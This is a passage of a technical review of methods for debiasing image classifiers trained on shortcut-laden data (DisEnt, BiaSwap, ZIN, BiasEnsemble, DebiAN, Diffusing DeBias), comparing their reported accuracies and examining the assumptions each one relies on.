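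Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, found that LfF and DisEnt performed almost identically at σ = 1%, scoring 96.88% and 96.87%. They used a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, and randomly altered the training images by rotation, cropping and shifts in colour. Their own method, which shows the network the likely exceptions more often and synthesises nothing beyond those alterations, reached 98.35%. At σ = 0.5% DisEnt beat LfF, by 94.56% to 91.35%, but their method was again better, at 96.88%. Ahn and colleagues had added the alterations because of Lee and colleagues' argument about diversity. Rotation easily gives a digit new slants, so simple alterations may supply much of the variety that DisEnt was designed to create. Shifting the colours is less neutral on this dataset, since colour is the bias attribute.

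The DisEnt paper also reports an ablation, which adds the method's parts one at a time. On Colored MNIST at σ = 1%, the vanilla model reached 52.09% accuracy, and the two encoders without swapping reached 74.03%. Swapping from the start gave 72.29%, and delayed swapping gave 81.73%. The encoders alone beat LfF's result in the paper's main table by 12 points, even though both use the same weights. Less than half of DisEnt's reported lead came from synthetic exceptions.

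On BFFHQ the same four steps gave 56.87%, 59.40%, 61.27% and 63.87%. Lee and colleagues state that swapping from the start hurts performance, but it did so only on Colored MNIST, where the drop was smaller than the variation between runs. Delaying the swap was better on both datasets.

For Corrupted CIFAR-10 at σ = 1%, the ablation gives 52.31% for the full method, while the main table gives 36.49%. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because it and its margin of ±1.00 match the result for BAR at σ = 1% in another version of the paper, which included BAR in both tables. The main table's figure is more reliable, and it is close to the 36.35% that Ahn and colleagues obtained for DisEnt.

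Lee and colleagues also tested whether the two vectors held different information by shuffling the bias vectors of a trained model and measuring each classifier's accuracy. On Colored MNIST, C_i's accuracy at naming the digit fell only from 76.08% to 71.40%, and C_b's accuracy at naming the colour fell from 98.07% to 94.29%, which is good evidence of separation. On BFFHQ, C_b identified gender correctly 49.00% of the time before shuffling and 51.60% after. With two genders, that is no better than guessing, so the small change does not show whether the encoders had separated age from gender. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult, especially for closely linked attributes such as these.

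Tuning is another difficulty. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, they set λ_dis and λ_b to 5 at σ = 1% and 2%, but to 1 at σ = 0.5% and 5%. Someone without bias labels would not know σ, so they could not use it to choose between these settings.

### How BiaSwap translates images

Kim, Lee and Choo, who had also worked on DisEnt, generated actual images in *BiaSwap* (2021). Their method divides the training images into likely bias-aligned and likely bias-conflicting ones, gives the aligned images the bias attributes of the conflicting ones, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the original and generated images together.

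For the division, they train a biased classifier with generalised cross-entropy, again with q = 0.7. Each image then receives a score:

score = | correct − confidence |

Here "correct" is 1 if the classifier predicts the right class and 0 if not, and "confidence" is the highest probability it assigns to any class. A red 0 that the classifier correctly labels with 98% confidence scores 0.02. A green 0 that it labels as a 1 with 95% confidence scores 0.95. If it labels a green 0 correctly with 40% confidence, the score is 0.60. The formula is less sensible for low-confidence mistakes, because a wrong answer with 40% confidence scores 0.40, which is lower than the score for a correct answer with the same confidence.

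BiaSwap marks an image as bias-conflicting if its score is above the training-set mean. This does not require knowing σ, but the threshold can be very low. If 99 images score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, the mean is 0.029. An aligned image that the classifier gets right with 96% confidence scores 0.04 and would count as an exception. The rule also marks some images as exceptions when the data contains none, unless every score is identical.

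Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of this division at σ = 1%, using precision (the share of marked images that belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category that the method finds). They averaged both measures over the aligned and conflicting categories. Average precision was 97.54% on Colored MNIST, 60.70% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 65.52% on BFFHQ. These averages make the division look better than it is, because when 99% of images are aligned, precision for the aligned category is close to 100% almost automatically. Precision for the exceptions must then be about 95%, 22% and 32% respectively. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, nearly four in five images marked as exceptions were actually aligned. On BFFHQ, the published figures imply that the method also missed more than half of the real exceptions.

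The translation uses a swapping autoencoder, an existing type of image generator. Its encoder turns each image into a content code and a style code, and its generator turns the two codes back into an image. Training combines several goals:

- The image rebuilt from its own two codes should match the original, pixel by pixel.
- A second network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell generated images from real ones.
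- When the generator combines the content of one image with the style of another, small patches of the result should look as if they came from the second image. Another discriminator judges this by comparing patches.

An ordinary swapping autoencoder takes these patches from random places, so "style" can mean any aspect of an image's appearance. BiaSwap instead takes more patches from the places that the biased classifier uses. It finds them with a class activation map, which estimates how much each location contributes to the score for a class c:

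I_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c × f_k(x, y)

Here f_k(x, y) is the strength of the network's k-th feature at location (x, y), and w_k^c is the weight of that feature in the score for class c. The probability of taking a patch from a location is proportional to e raised to the power of its importance, I_c(x, y), so a location with an importance of 3 is about seven times as likely to supply a patch as one with an importance of 1. Since the classifier relies on the shortcut, the patches should mostly show the bias attribute, and the generator should learn to transfer that attribute in particular.

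In one published example, BiaSwap combines images of a young woman and a young man to produce a young man with the woman's sunglasses and smile. Both source images belong to the same class. This matters because, in a dataset where 0s are usually red, a red 1 is an exception, but giving its colour to a 0 would produce another typical red 0.

### BiaSwap's results

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three results columns show accuracy on unbiased test sets for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, and on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ and BAR. The last two columns show accuracy on bias-aligned images.

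| Dataset | σ | Vanilla | LfF | BiaSwap | LfF, aligned | BiaSwap, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 79.54 | 84.72 | 90.85 | 80.33 | 97.95 |
| | 2% | 62.62 | 75.88 | 85.29 | 69.14 | 98.33 |
| | 1% | 48.76 | 70.05 | 83.74 | 62.33 | 98.45 |
| | 0.5% | 32.67 | 61.61 | 85.76 | 72.85 | 98.49 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 35.68 | 42.32 | 41.62 | 62.74 | 95.53 |
| | 2% | 29.68 | 35.23 | 35.25 | 73.41 | 94.82 |
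| | 1% | 24.51 | 29.27 | 32.54 | 74.73 | 96.98 |
| | 0.5% | 23.12 | 27.10 | 29.11 | 80.90 | 96.82 |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 51.03 | 55.61 | 58.87 | 59.85 | 99.13 |
| BAR | none set | 49.59 | 52.13 | 52.40 | 91.67 | 93.33 |

On Colored MNIST, where the division worked well, BiaSwap beat LfF by 6 to 24 points. It did slightly better at σ = 0.5% than at 1% or 2%, despite having fewer exceptions to copy from. Kim and colleagues don't report variation between runs for these results, so this difference may be due to chance. On BAR, BiaSwap beat LfF by about 0.3 points, or two images if the evaluation set has its original 654.

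Kim and colleagues count BiaSwap's high accuracy on aligned images as a strength, because a good classifier should handle both aligned and conflicting images. They suggest that LfF does badly on aligned images because it gives too much weight to a few exceptions. Their argument is convincing for Colored MNIST, but on Corrupted CIFAR-10, BiaSwap's high score on aligned images is a sign that it still uses the shortcut. A classifier that ignored the corruption would score about the same on aligned and conflicting images. At σ = 1%, BiaSwap classified 96.98% of aligned images correctly but, based on its unbiased accuracy of 32.54%, only about 25% of conflicting ones.

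The same calculation gives LfF about 24% on conflicting images, so most of BiaSwap's three-point lead came from the aligned tenth of the test set. At σ = 2% and 5%, LfF was better on conflicting images by roughly two and four points, respectively. BFFHQ has a similar gap of 40 points between aligned and conflicting images, but BiaSwap beat LfF on both.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a less targeted change to the images' appearance would be enough, using an earlier technique that gives images unrelated textures. Unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST was 40.79%, compared with 48.76% for the vanilla model. On BFFHQ it was 69.86%, compared with 74.86% for the vanilla model and 78.98% for BiaSwap. They suggest that the technique did worse because the altered images looked unrealistic and the changes ignored the bias, but the experiment does not show which mattered more.

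### Choosing between features and images

DisEnt's new examples take almost no extra computation, since a swap only reorders vectors that the network has already computed. They are also as varied as the aligned images they come from. But people can't tell by looking at a swapped vector whether it represents a green 0. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a separate decoder to turn the vectors back into pictures, and on Colored MNIST the colour changed while the digit stayed the same. However, the pictures were blurry, and for faces the decoder also needed a discriminator, which makes the method less simple.

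A person can look at BiaSwap's new images and notice if a face has changed age as well as gender. However, BiaSwap must train an image generator on the biased data before it can train the final classifier. Kim and colleagues say that translation remains difficult when the bias is complex or there are few training images. Hwang and colleagues object to both approaches, saying that carefully tuned generators and separated features are hard to apply to real-world data.

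The published scores do not show which method is better. At σ = 1%, BiaSwap scored 2 points higher than DisEnt on Colored MNIST and 4 points lower on Corrupted CIFAR-10, but the two papers' LfF baselines also differ, by 8 points on Colored MNIST and 4 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Their BFFHQ results are not directly comparable because they use different values of σ.

Both methods depend on a biased model that learns the bias attribute and little else. If DisEnt's bias encoder also captures part of the digit's shape, each swap moves that part to an image with a different label. If BiaSwap's classifier relies on the shape, the generator transfers the shape because it uses the classifier's activation map to decide what to transfer. Lee and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that LfF's biased network also learns something from the exceptions, and DisEnt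 trains its bias branch with the same loss.

DisEnt helped little or not at all when images contained several shortcuts at once. Ahn and colleagues built a dataset in which each image combines a digit with a letter, a piece of clothing and a Japanese character, all in colour. The digit is the class, and the other three objects and the four colours are seven bias attributes. When each attribute departed from its usual value in 10% of images, DisEnt scored 25.75%, against 25.23% for the vanilla model. At 20% it scored 61.62%, slightly below the vanilla model's 62.06%. Ahn and colleagues' resampling method scored 61.38% and 89.09% respectively at the same two levels. Their method also starts from a biased network trained with generalised cross-entropy, so that loss alone cannot explain why DisEnt helped so little.

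## Why images and class labels alone cannot reveal the bias (2022)

LfF, DisEnt and BiaSwap all treat whatever a network learns most easily as the bias. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, without such an assumption, no algorithm can work out from images and class labels alone which property defines the class. Any such dataset has a second possible explanation, in which a bias attribute helps to define the class. Both explanations imply the same distribution of images and labels, so more images of the same kind would not help to tell them apart. An algorithm therefore gives the same answer whichever explanation is true, and that answer is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

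### Two explanations of one dataset

Lin and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and two properties, which can stand for shape and colour. Shape matches the class in 75% of images and colour in 85%. Within each class, whether the shape matches is independent of whether the colour does, so the probabilities multiply:

| Shape matches | Colour matches | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
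| yes | yes | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 |
| yes | no | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
| no | yes | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 |
| no | no | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 |

Two explanations fit this table. Either shape defines the class, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and colour tends to follow the label, or colour defines the class, 15% of the labels are wrong, and shape tends to follow the label.

They differ only in what happens when conditions change. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as the scans from one hospital. Suppose the images come in equal numbers from two environments. The next table shows the percentage of images in which each property matches the class.

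| Explanation | Environment | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape defines the class | 1 | 75 | 80 |
| | 2 | 75 | 90 |
| Colour defines the class | 1 | 80 | 85 |
| | 2 | 70 | 85 |
| Either | 1 and 2 mixed | 75 | 85 |

Anyone who knows which environment each image came from can see which property has a stable link to the class. Pooling the images without environment labels removes that evidence.

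### The theorem

Lin and colleagues call the direct causes of the label invariant features (V) and the others spurious features (S). These correspond to the intrinsic and bias attributes. Let Y be the label and X the image, which contains both V and S. The theorem states that, if P(S, Y) ≠ 0, there are alternative features V′ and S′ such that

- V′ differs from V and includes at least part of S;
- V′ and S′, together with random noise, generate the same distribution P(X, Y).

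The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in either order:

P(V) × P(Y | V) × P(S | Y, V) = P(S) × P(Y | S) × P(V | Y, S)

The left side describes a process that picks a shape, then a label that depends on the shape, and then a colour. The right side starts with the colour. Lin and colleagues show that this reversed process is always possible. In the example, the reversed process picks a colour at random, then a label that matches the colour with probability 0.85, and then a shape according to how often each shape occurs with that label and colour. If V has several components, the proof swaps only one of them with S.

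The reversed process must be mathematically possible, but it need not be plausible. Anyone who can read knows that colour does not make a digit a 7, but the images and labels do not contain that knowledge.

### Two mirrored datasets

To test this, Lin and colleagues compared methods with and without access to the environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced IRM, which requires the environment of each training image. It looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. If shape defines the class, colour does not qualify, because a classifier using colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other.

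EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed, tries to infer the environments instead:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training images into two groups so that the link between the model's predictions and the true classes differs as much as possible between the groups.
3. Treat the groups as environments and run a method that needs them, such as IRM or group DRO.

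Creager and colleagues proved that if the reference model uses only the bias attribute, the best division of the images puts the bias-aligned ones in one group and the bias-conflicting ones in the other.

The experiment used a version of Colored MNIST from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which differs from the ten-class version used to test LfF and DisEnt. It has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so even a classifier that recognises every digit by its shape can score only about 75%. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set.

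Lin and colleagues then built a mirrored dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour defines the class and shape is the bias attribute. In its test set, shape matches the label in only 10% of images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Environments given | Shape defines the class | Colour defines the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
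| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Trained on the true feature only | not needed | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Once the environments are mixed, the two training sets have the same probabilities, and only the test sets differ. Each method that doesn't use environments behaves almost identically on the two training sets. LfF's training accuracy, for example, was 76.7% on one and 76.6% on the other. A classifier that used only shape would score about 75% on the first test set and 10% on the second, while one that used only colour would score about 10% and 85%. EIIL's results are close to those of the shape classifier and LfF's are close to those of the colour classifier. IRM did well on both datasets.

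The theorem does not explain why LfF did badly when shape defined the class, since colour was the stronger cue there and LfF's assumption should have held. The wrong labels may be the cause. In a quarter of the images whose colour does not match the label, the shape does not match either, and LfF gives extra weight to images like these.

Knowing the environments does not guarantee success. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied a similar example in which shape matched the class 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%, depending on the environment. After they reversed the link between colour and class, the predictor found by the simplified form of IRM used in practice had a loss of 0.38, worse than ordinary training (0.28) and a predictor based only on shape (0.18).

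### Is the assumption reasonable?

Defenders of these methods can reply that their developers never claimed they work without assumptions. Nam and colleagues say that LfF is for biases that are easier to learn than the class, since only those do harm. The theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary, but it does not show that this one is usually false. Lin and colleagues themselves credit assumptions of this kind for the good results of earlier methods, and ask researchers to state them more explicitly. The assumption can also work on less artificial images, such as those in Waterbirds, where EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. This closed about three quarters of the gap to group DRO, which uses bias labels.

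This reply is convincing when someone already knows that the model relies on a harmful shortcut. Without that knowledge, debiasing can damage a model that was working well. When colour defined the class, the vanilla model scored 80.1%, but EIIL reduced accuracy to 17.8%.

Creager and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method, EIIL, by varying the share of wrong labels in two-class Colored MNIST. With more than 20% wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With fewer than 10% wrong, shape was the better predictor, so ordinary training did well, but EIIL failed because its reference model had learned shape. EIIL did well at every level of label noise when they used a hand-coded reference model that relied only on colour, so the earlier failure came from a reference model that had not picked up the bias.

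Tests on graphs, which are data made up of linked parts, such as molecules, give similar evidence. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) tested DisC, a graph method that isolates the shortcut with generalised cross-entropy, as DisEnt does. When the true feature had a strength of 0.8 and the spurious one 0.6, DisC scored 60.47%, against 77.33% for ordinary training, with a standard deviation of almost 18 points across runs. DisC also scored below ordinary training when the spurious feature was stronger, so wrongly assuming that the spurious feature is stronger cannot be its only problem.

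### What extra information is enough

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses additional information about each image, such as when or where someone took it. One part of the method uses this information, Z, to divide the images into environments in which the classifier's current features are as unstable as possible. The other part looks for features that remain stable. Under some further technical assumptions, ZIN finds the invariant features if Z meets two conditions:

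- Once the invariant features are known, no division based on Z reveals anything more about the class.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its link to the class.

ZIN may discard an invariant feature if Z breaks the first condition, and may keep a spurious one if Z breaks the second. Lin and colleagues also show that a division based on the images and labels can break the first condition. A search that can use the labels can put all the images of one class in the same environment, which makes even an invariant feature look unstable. EIIL's search can do this because it assigns each training image to an environment separately.

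The conditions rule out some information that seems useful. When classifying land cover from satellite data in a new region, ZIN was 66.06% accurate with location as Z, but 62.50% accurate with climate as Z. EIIL, which used neither, was 64.79% accurate. Climate helps determine what grows in a place, so it gives direct information about the class.

On CelebA, Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling, with gender as the bias attribute, and gave ZIN other annotated attributes but not gender. Its worst test accuracy was 47.62% with one attribute, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with seven, compared with 47.58% for the vanilla model and 75.03% for IRM with environments based on gender. This is a looser test of the theory than it seems, because one of the seven attributes is high cheekbones, which arguably breaks the first condition since smiling raises the cheeks. Human annotators also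 had to supply the attributes, even though these are not bias labels.

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looks for Z within the image. Its method, TIVA, needs a feature that is independent of the class but affects how every spurious feature relates to the class. Season could be such a feature if people photograph cows equally often in summer and winter but there is grass only in summer. The method is consistent with the theorem because it assumes that such a feature exists and that independence in the data reflects the absence of a causal link. Either assumption may fail for a given set of photographs.

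### When inferred groups are good enough

Even a correct division into aligned and conflicting images may not be enough. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) identify two requirements for the groups used in this kind of training. Every spurious feature's correlation with the class must differ between groups, or the classifier can keep using that feature without penalty. Each class must also make up the same proportion of images in every group.

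Dividing the data into a majority and a minority breaks the first requirement when there are two independent biases of different strengths. The groups expose the stronger bias, but the best classifier under this training still uses the weaker one. Chen, Xiong and colleagues tested this on digits with both a misleading colour and a misleading patch. When they selected models on data like the training set, IRM with the true majority and minority groups reached 50.67%, almost the same as ordinary training (50.64%), so mistakes in finding the groups did not cause the failure. Their method, SCILL, makes finer groups from the reference model's predictions and balances the classes within them. It reached 62.49%, but its guarantee requires a reference model that uses only spurious features.

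Inferred groups can also help choose a method's settings. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use EIIL to divide the validation set into environments and select the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment. Within a class, the share of minority images differed between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average, enough to make the comparison informative without bias labels. For training, they still assume that images with a high loss tend to belong to the minority.

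### Why synthesis needs the same assumption

To make a new bias-conflicting image, a generator has to change the bias attribute and preserve the intrinsic one, so it needs a signal that distinguishes the two. DisEnt and BiaSwap both get this signal from a biased model, so they depend on the assumption that the bias attribute is easier to learn than the intrinsic one.

Synthesis can do harm if it relies on a wrong guess about which property defines the class. Chen, Bian and colleagues analysed methods that combine the supposedly class-defining part of one graph with the rest of another and keep the first graph's label. Their example has the same percentages as Lin and colleagues', so shape and colour can again stand in for the two parts. If the method correctly identifies shape as the class-defining part, shape still matches the label in 75% of the new examples, while colour matches in only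 50%, which is chance. If it reverses the two, colour still matches in 85% and shape falls to 50%, so a classifier trained on the new data learns to ignore the property that defines the class.

The damage in the experiments was smaller than in this worst case. When the true feature had a strength of 0.8 and the spurious one 0.9, a method of this kind called GREA scored 50.34%, against 53.37% for the same type of network without the generated graphs. When the true feature's strength was 0.7 and the spurious one's was still 0.9, GREA scored 39.01%, against 38.28%. GREA did not consistently lower the score, but it did not remove the shortcut either.

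Better image quality would not solve this problem, because a generator can change the wrong feature and still produce a flawless image. The missing information has to come from outside the training set, for example from a person who inspects the generated images or, in later methods, from a vision-language model trained on captioned images.

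## Identifying the exceptions more accurately (2022 to 2025)

LfF, DisEnt and BiaSwap all need a biased model that misclassifies the exceptions. Even when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the class, the biased model can memorise the exceptions because it trains on them too. Their loss then falls to the level of the bias-aligned images, and the method misses them. From 2022, researchers shifted their focus from the debiased model to the biased one and tried to keep the exceptions from influencing it.

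### How the biased model learns the exceptions

In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee and colleagues trained LfF's biased network on BFFHQ at σ = 1% and tested it on images of young men and old women. A network that judged age only by gender would get nearly all of these wrong. LfF's biased network got 55.84% right, so it had learned a good deal about age despite being trained with generalised cross-entropy. The problem was milder on Colored MNIST, where the biased network scored 15.02% on the unbiased test set, compared with 10% for a network that uses only colour.

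Exceptions are even harder to find among training images than among new ones, because networks memorise the images they train on. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, scored each training image by how little probability a network gave to its class, and marked those above a threshold as exceptions. On Colored MNIST at σ = 2%, they set the threshold so that over 90% of the marked images were true exceptions. They then found only 0.8% of all the exceptions with an ordinary network, and 23.4% with a network trained with generalised cross-entropy, as in LfF.

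Lee and colleagues used true bias labels to remove exceptions from the biased network's training data, then measured the effect on the final classifier. The debiased network still trained on all the images. With 80% of the exceptions removed, LfF's accuracy rose from 58.48% to 81.58% on Colored MNIST and from 62.10% to 79.36% on BFFHQ. The starting accuracies are low because the biased network used ordinary cross-entropy here. When they also removed 80% of the aligned images, accuracy fell to 63.21% on Colored MNIST and 69.12% on BFFHQ. A good filter therefore has to remove most exceptions while keeping enough aligned images for the biased network to learn the shortcut.

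### BiasEnsemble: filtering by majority vote

Lee and colleagues' method, BiasEnsemble, builds such a filter without bias labels:

1. Train five networks from different random starting points with generalised cross-entropy, for only 1,000 updates each.
2. For each network, mark an image as bias-aligned if the network gives its class a probability of at least 0.99.
3. Keep the images that at least three networks mark as aligned.
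4. Train LfF's biased network on the kept images, with ordinary cross-entropy, and the debiased network on all images with LfF's weights.

The biased network still computes a loss for the removed images, and this loss should now be high, giving those images large weights. The five short runs add 5,000 updates to a main run of 50,000.

The vote helps because a bias such as gender has several visible signs, and each network may rely on different ones. On BFFHQ, the image regions that most influenced one network covered 98% of the lips but only 4% of the hair. The regions that most influenced another covered 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows. Results were less stable with one network than with five. On Dogs & Cats, a set of photographs in which fur colour is the bias attribute, the standard deviation between runs was 6.63 points with one network and 1.13 with five.

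The next table shows how well the filter worked at σ = 1% and how it changed LfF's accuracy. All figures are percentages. Accuracy is measured on an unbiased test set for Colored MNIST and on bias-conflicting images for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Exceptions removed | Aligned images removed | LfF | LfF with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 98.6 | 0.04 | 76.81 | 81.17 |
| BFFHQ | 75.6 | 7.8 | 69.24 | 75.08 |
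| Dogs & Cats | 90.5 | 11.4 | 71.72 | 81.52 |
| BAR | 48.6 | 1.6 | 70.16 | 73.36 |

Aligned images are so common that removing even a small share of them greatly lowers the filter's precision. On BFFHQ the filter removed about 145 exceptions and nearly 1,500 aligned images, so only about 9% of the removed images were bias-conflicting. This did little harm because each wrongly removed image only leaves the biased network with one fewer training image. The same list would be a poor source of exceptions for a method like BiaSwap, which copies their bias attributes.

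A stricter vote did worse than the majority vote. It appears from the published counts to have kept an image only if all five networks marked it as aligned. On BFFHQ, it kept 2.29% of the exceptions but only 57.48% of the aligned images, and final accuracy was 70.00%, compared with 75.08% for the majority vote. On Colored MNIST, averaging five biased networks without any filtering lowered LfF's accuracy to 66.73%, because each network kept learning from the exceptions.

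BiasEnsemble also improved DisEnt on every dataset, by up to 15 points on Dogs & Cats. On BFFHQ at σ = 5%, LfF (79.80%) and DisEnt (80.68%) both did worse than the vanilla model (82.88%) without BiasEnsemble. Adding it raised them to 85.48% and 84.84%. Lee and colleagues report each run's best accuracy on the test set, so these scores are all somewhat inflated.

### DebiAN: searching for unequal performance

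BiasEnsemble keeps LfF's definition of bias as whatever is easiest to learn. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, by Li, Hoogs and Xu, starts instead from a fairness criterion called equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to recognise a class equally often in two groups of images. Its method, DebiAN, alternates between training two networks. The discoverer learns to find the groups for which the classifier violates this criterion most, and the classifier learns to perform better on the group it handles badly.

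For each image i, the discoverer outputs a probability d_i of belonging to group A, and 1 − d_i of belonging to group B. Let p_i be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Among n images of one class, the classifier's average confidence in each group is

P_A = Σ d_i p_i / Σ d_i

P_B = Σ (1 − d_i) p_i / Σ (1 − d_i)

With the classifier fixed, the discoverer minimises

L_D = −log |P_A − P_B| − log(1 − |Σ (2d_i − 1)| / n)

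The first term is small when the two averages are far apart. The second penalises very unequal groups. Without it, the discoverer could put every image in one group, and the average of the empty group would count as zero. With the discoverer fixed, the classifier then minimises

L_C = −(1/n) × Σ (1 + w_i) log p_i

where w_i is the image's probability of belonging to the group with the lower average.

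Suppose a batch has three red 0s with p = 0.9 and one green 0 with p = 0.2. If the discoverer sets d to 0.9 for the red ones and 0.1 for the green one, P_A is 0.875 and P_B is 0.375. The difference of 0.5 makes the first term about 0.69. In the classifier's loss, the green 0 gets a weight of 1.9 and each red 0 a weight of 1.1.

This weighting is mild because no image can count more than twice as much as another. At σ = 1%, even perfectly identified exceptions would carry only about 2% of the total weight. The penalty on unequal groups also favours an even split when the true split is 99 to 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, though DebiAN was slightly less accurate without the penalty (70.6%, against 72.0% with it).

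DebiAN's advantage is clearest when there are two shortcuts. Li and colleagues built Multi-Color MNIST, in which the left half of the background matches the digit's usual colour in 99% of training images and the right half in 95%. LfF scored 98.6% on test images with only an unusual left colour but 4.7% on those with only an unusual right colour, because it had switched from the stronger shortcut to the weaker one. Its average over all four combinations was 52.0%, below the vanilla model's 57.4%, while DebiAN's was 72.0%. But when both colours were unusual, DebiAN scored only 16.0%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues' method later reached 24.3% on these images.

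On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 37.9% for the vanilla model, 43.3% for LfF and 52.9% for DebiAN. Li and colleagues chose the checkpoint by average validation accuracy, without bias labels. On the bias-conflicting images of BFFHQ, DebiAN reached 62.8%, compared with 58.87% for BiaSwap. It also outperformed BiaSwap and LfF on the small BAR dataset.

Lin and colleagues' theorem also applies to DebiAN, because DebiAN too uses only images and class labels. The group on which a classifier does badly may contain harder images, such as untidy digits, rather than reveal a bias. But people can inspect the groups and judge which explanation is right. For a classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes, DebiAN's discoverer separated bedrooms with small beds from those with large ones, and outdoor restaurants from indoor ones. The vanilla classifier did worse on bedrooms with small beds and on outdoor restaurants.

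### Diffusing DeBias: training the biased model on synthetic images

*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) trains the biased model only on generated bias-aligned images, so it never trains on the real exceptions and can't memorise them. Synthesis is usually used to create rare combinations for training the final classifier, as in DisEnt and BiaSwap. Diffusing DeBias instead generates more of the common combinations to make the biased model more biased, and trains the final classifier only on real images.

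The generator is a diffusion model. During training, a computer adds random noise to real images in up to 1,000 steps, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and its class. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. In some training steps the network doesn't receive the class, so it also learns to predict noise without it. Generation combines the two predictions:

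noise estimate = (1 + w) × (estimate given the class) − w × (estimate without the class)

A higher w pushes each image towards features that distinguish its class, and usually makes the images less varied. If 95% of waterbirds are on water, a water background is one of those features. Ciranni and colleagues argue that when at least 95% of a class is bias-aligned, the model mostly learns what the aligned images look like.

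The diffusion model does train on the real exceptions, so it could generate some new ones. Two people checked every synthetic image for the bias, and an automatic captioning system often mentioned land or water when describing the generated birds. Ciranni and colleagues take both checks as confirmation that the images carry the bias, but don't report how many were bias-conflicting. A few such images would probably matter less than real exceptions, because memorising a synthetic image does not directly lower the loss on a real one.

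They generated 1,000 images per class, at 64 × 64 pixels, and used them to train a biased classifier with ordinary cross-entropy. It then supplies information about the real training images in one of two ways:

- **Recipe I** marks an image as bias-conflicting if the biased classifier gets it wrong and its loss is more than three standard deviations above the average. Group DRO then trains the final classifier, with these marks in place of bias labels.
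- **Recipe II** is LfF with a different biased model. The biased classifier stays fixed, and its loss on each image goes into LfF's weight formula.

The table gives accuracy in per cent: worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, accuracy on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ, and average accuracy for the other two. ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The models in that row trained on a separate set of 57,200 images. "Best rival" is the highest score that Ciranni and colleagues list for another method without bias labels.

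| Dataset | σ | Vanilla | LfF | Best rival | Recipe I | Recipe II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 62.60 | 78.00 | 90.70 | 90.81 | 91.56 |
| BAR | none set | 51.85 | 62.98 | 69.88 | 70.40 | 72.81 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 60.13 | 62.97 | 73.60 | 74.67 | 70.93 |
| ImageNet-A | not known | 30.30 | not given | 35.97 | 39.80 | 37.53 |

On Waterbirds, Recipe II matched group DRO with true bias labels (91.40%). It beat the best rival by about 1 point on Waterbirds and BFFHQ, roughly 3 points on BAR and 4 on ImageNet-A. It also beat LfF by 8 to 14 points on the first three datasets, although the two use the same weight formula. The synthetic images may not account for all of that gain, because the new biased classifier is also a 121-layer network pretrained on a large photograph collection. The published ablations don't include the same network trained on the real biased data.

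The ablations show that the number of synthetic images matters. On Waterbirds, Recipe I scored 86.25% with 100 images and 90.81% with 2,000, while Recipe II reached 90.03% with only 200. Setting w to 1 worked best for both recipes, and other values between 0 and 5 lowered the score by about 1 to 4.5 points. In Recipe I, marking every misclassified image instead of only those with a very high loss made almost no difference on Waterbirds, but lowered accuracy on BFFHQ from 74.67% to 71.40%.

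Ciranni and colleagues report that this simpler rule correctly classified 89% of Waterbirds images and 96% of BFFHQ images as aligned or conflicting. Marking every image as aligned would score higher, at 95% and 99.5%, although they describe the rule's accuracy as very high. If these are ordinary accuracies over the training set, the rule made about 770 mistakes on BFFHQ, which has only 96 exceptions, so at most 11% of the images it marked as conflicting were exceptions. For Waterbirds the limit is about 31%. Group DRO evidently worked well even with very noisy groups.

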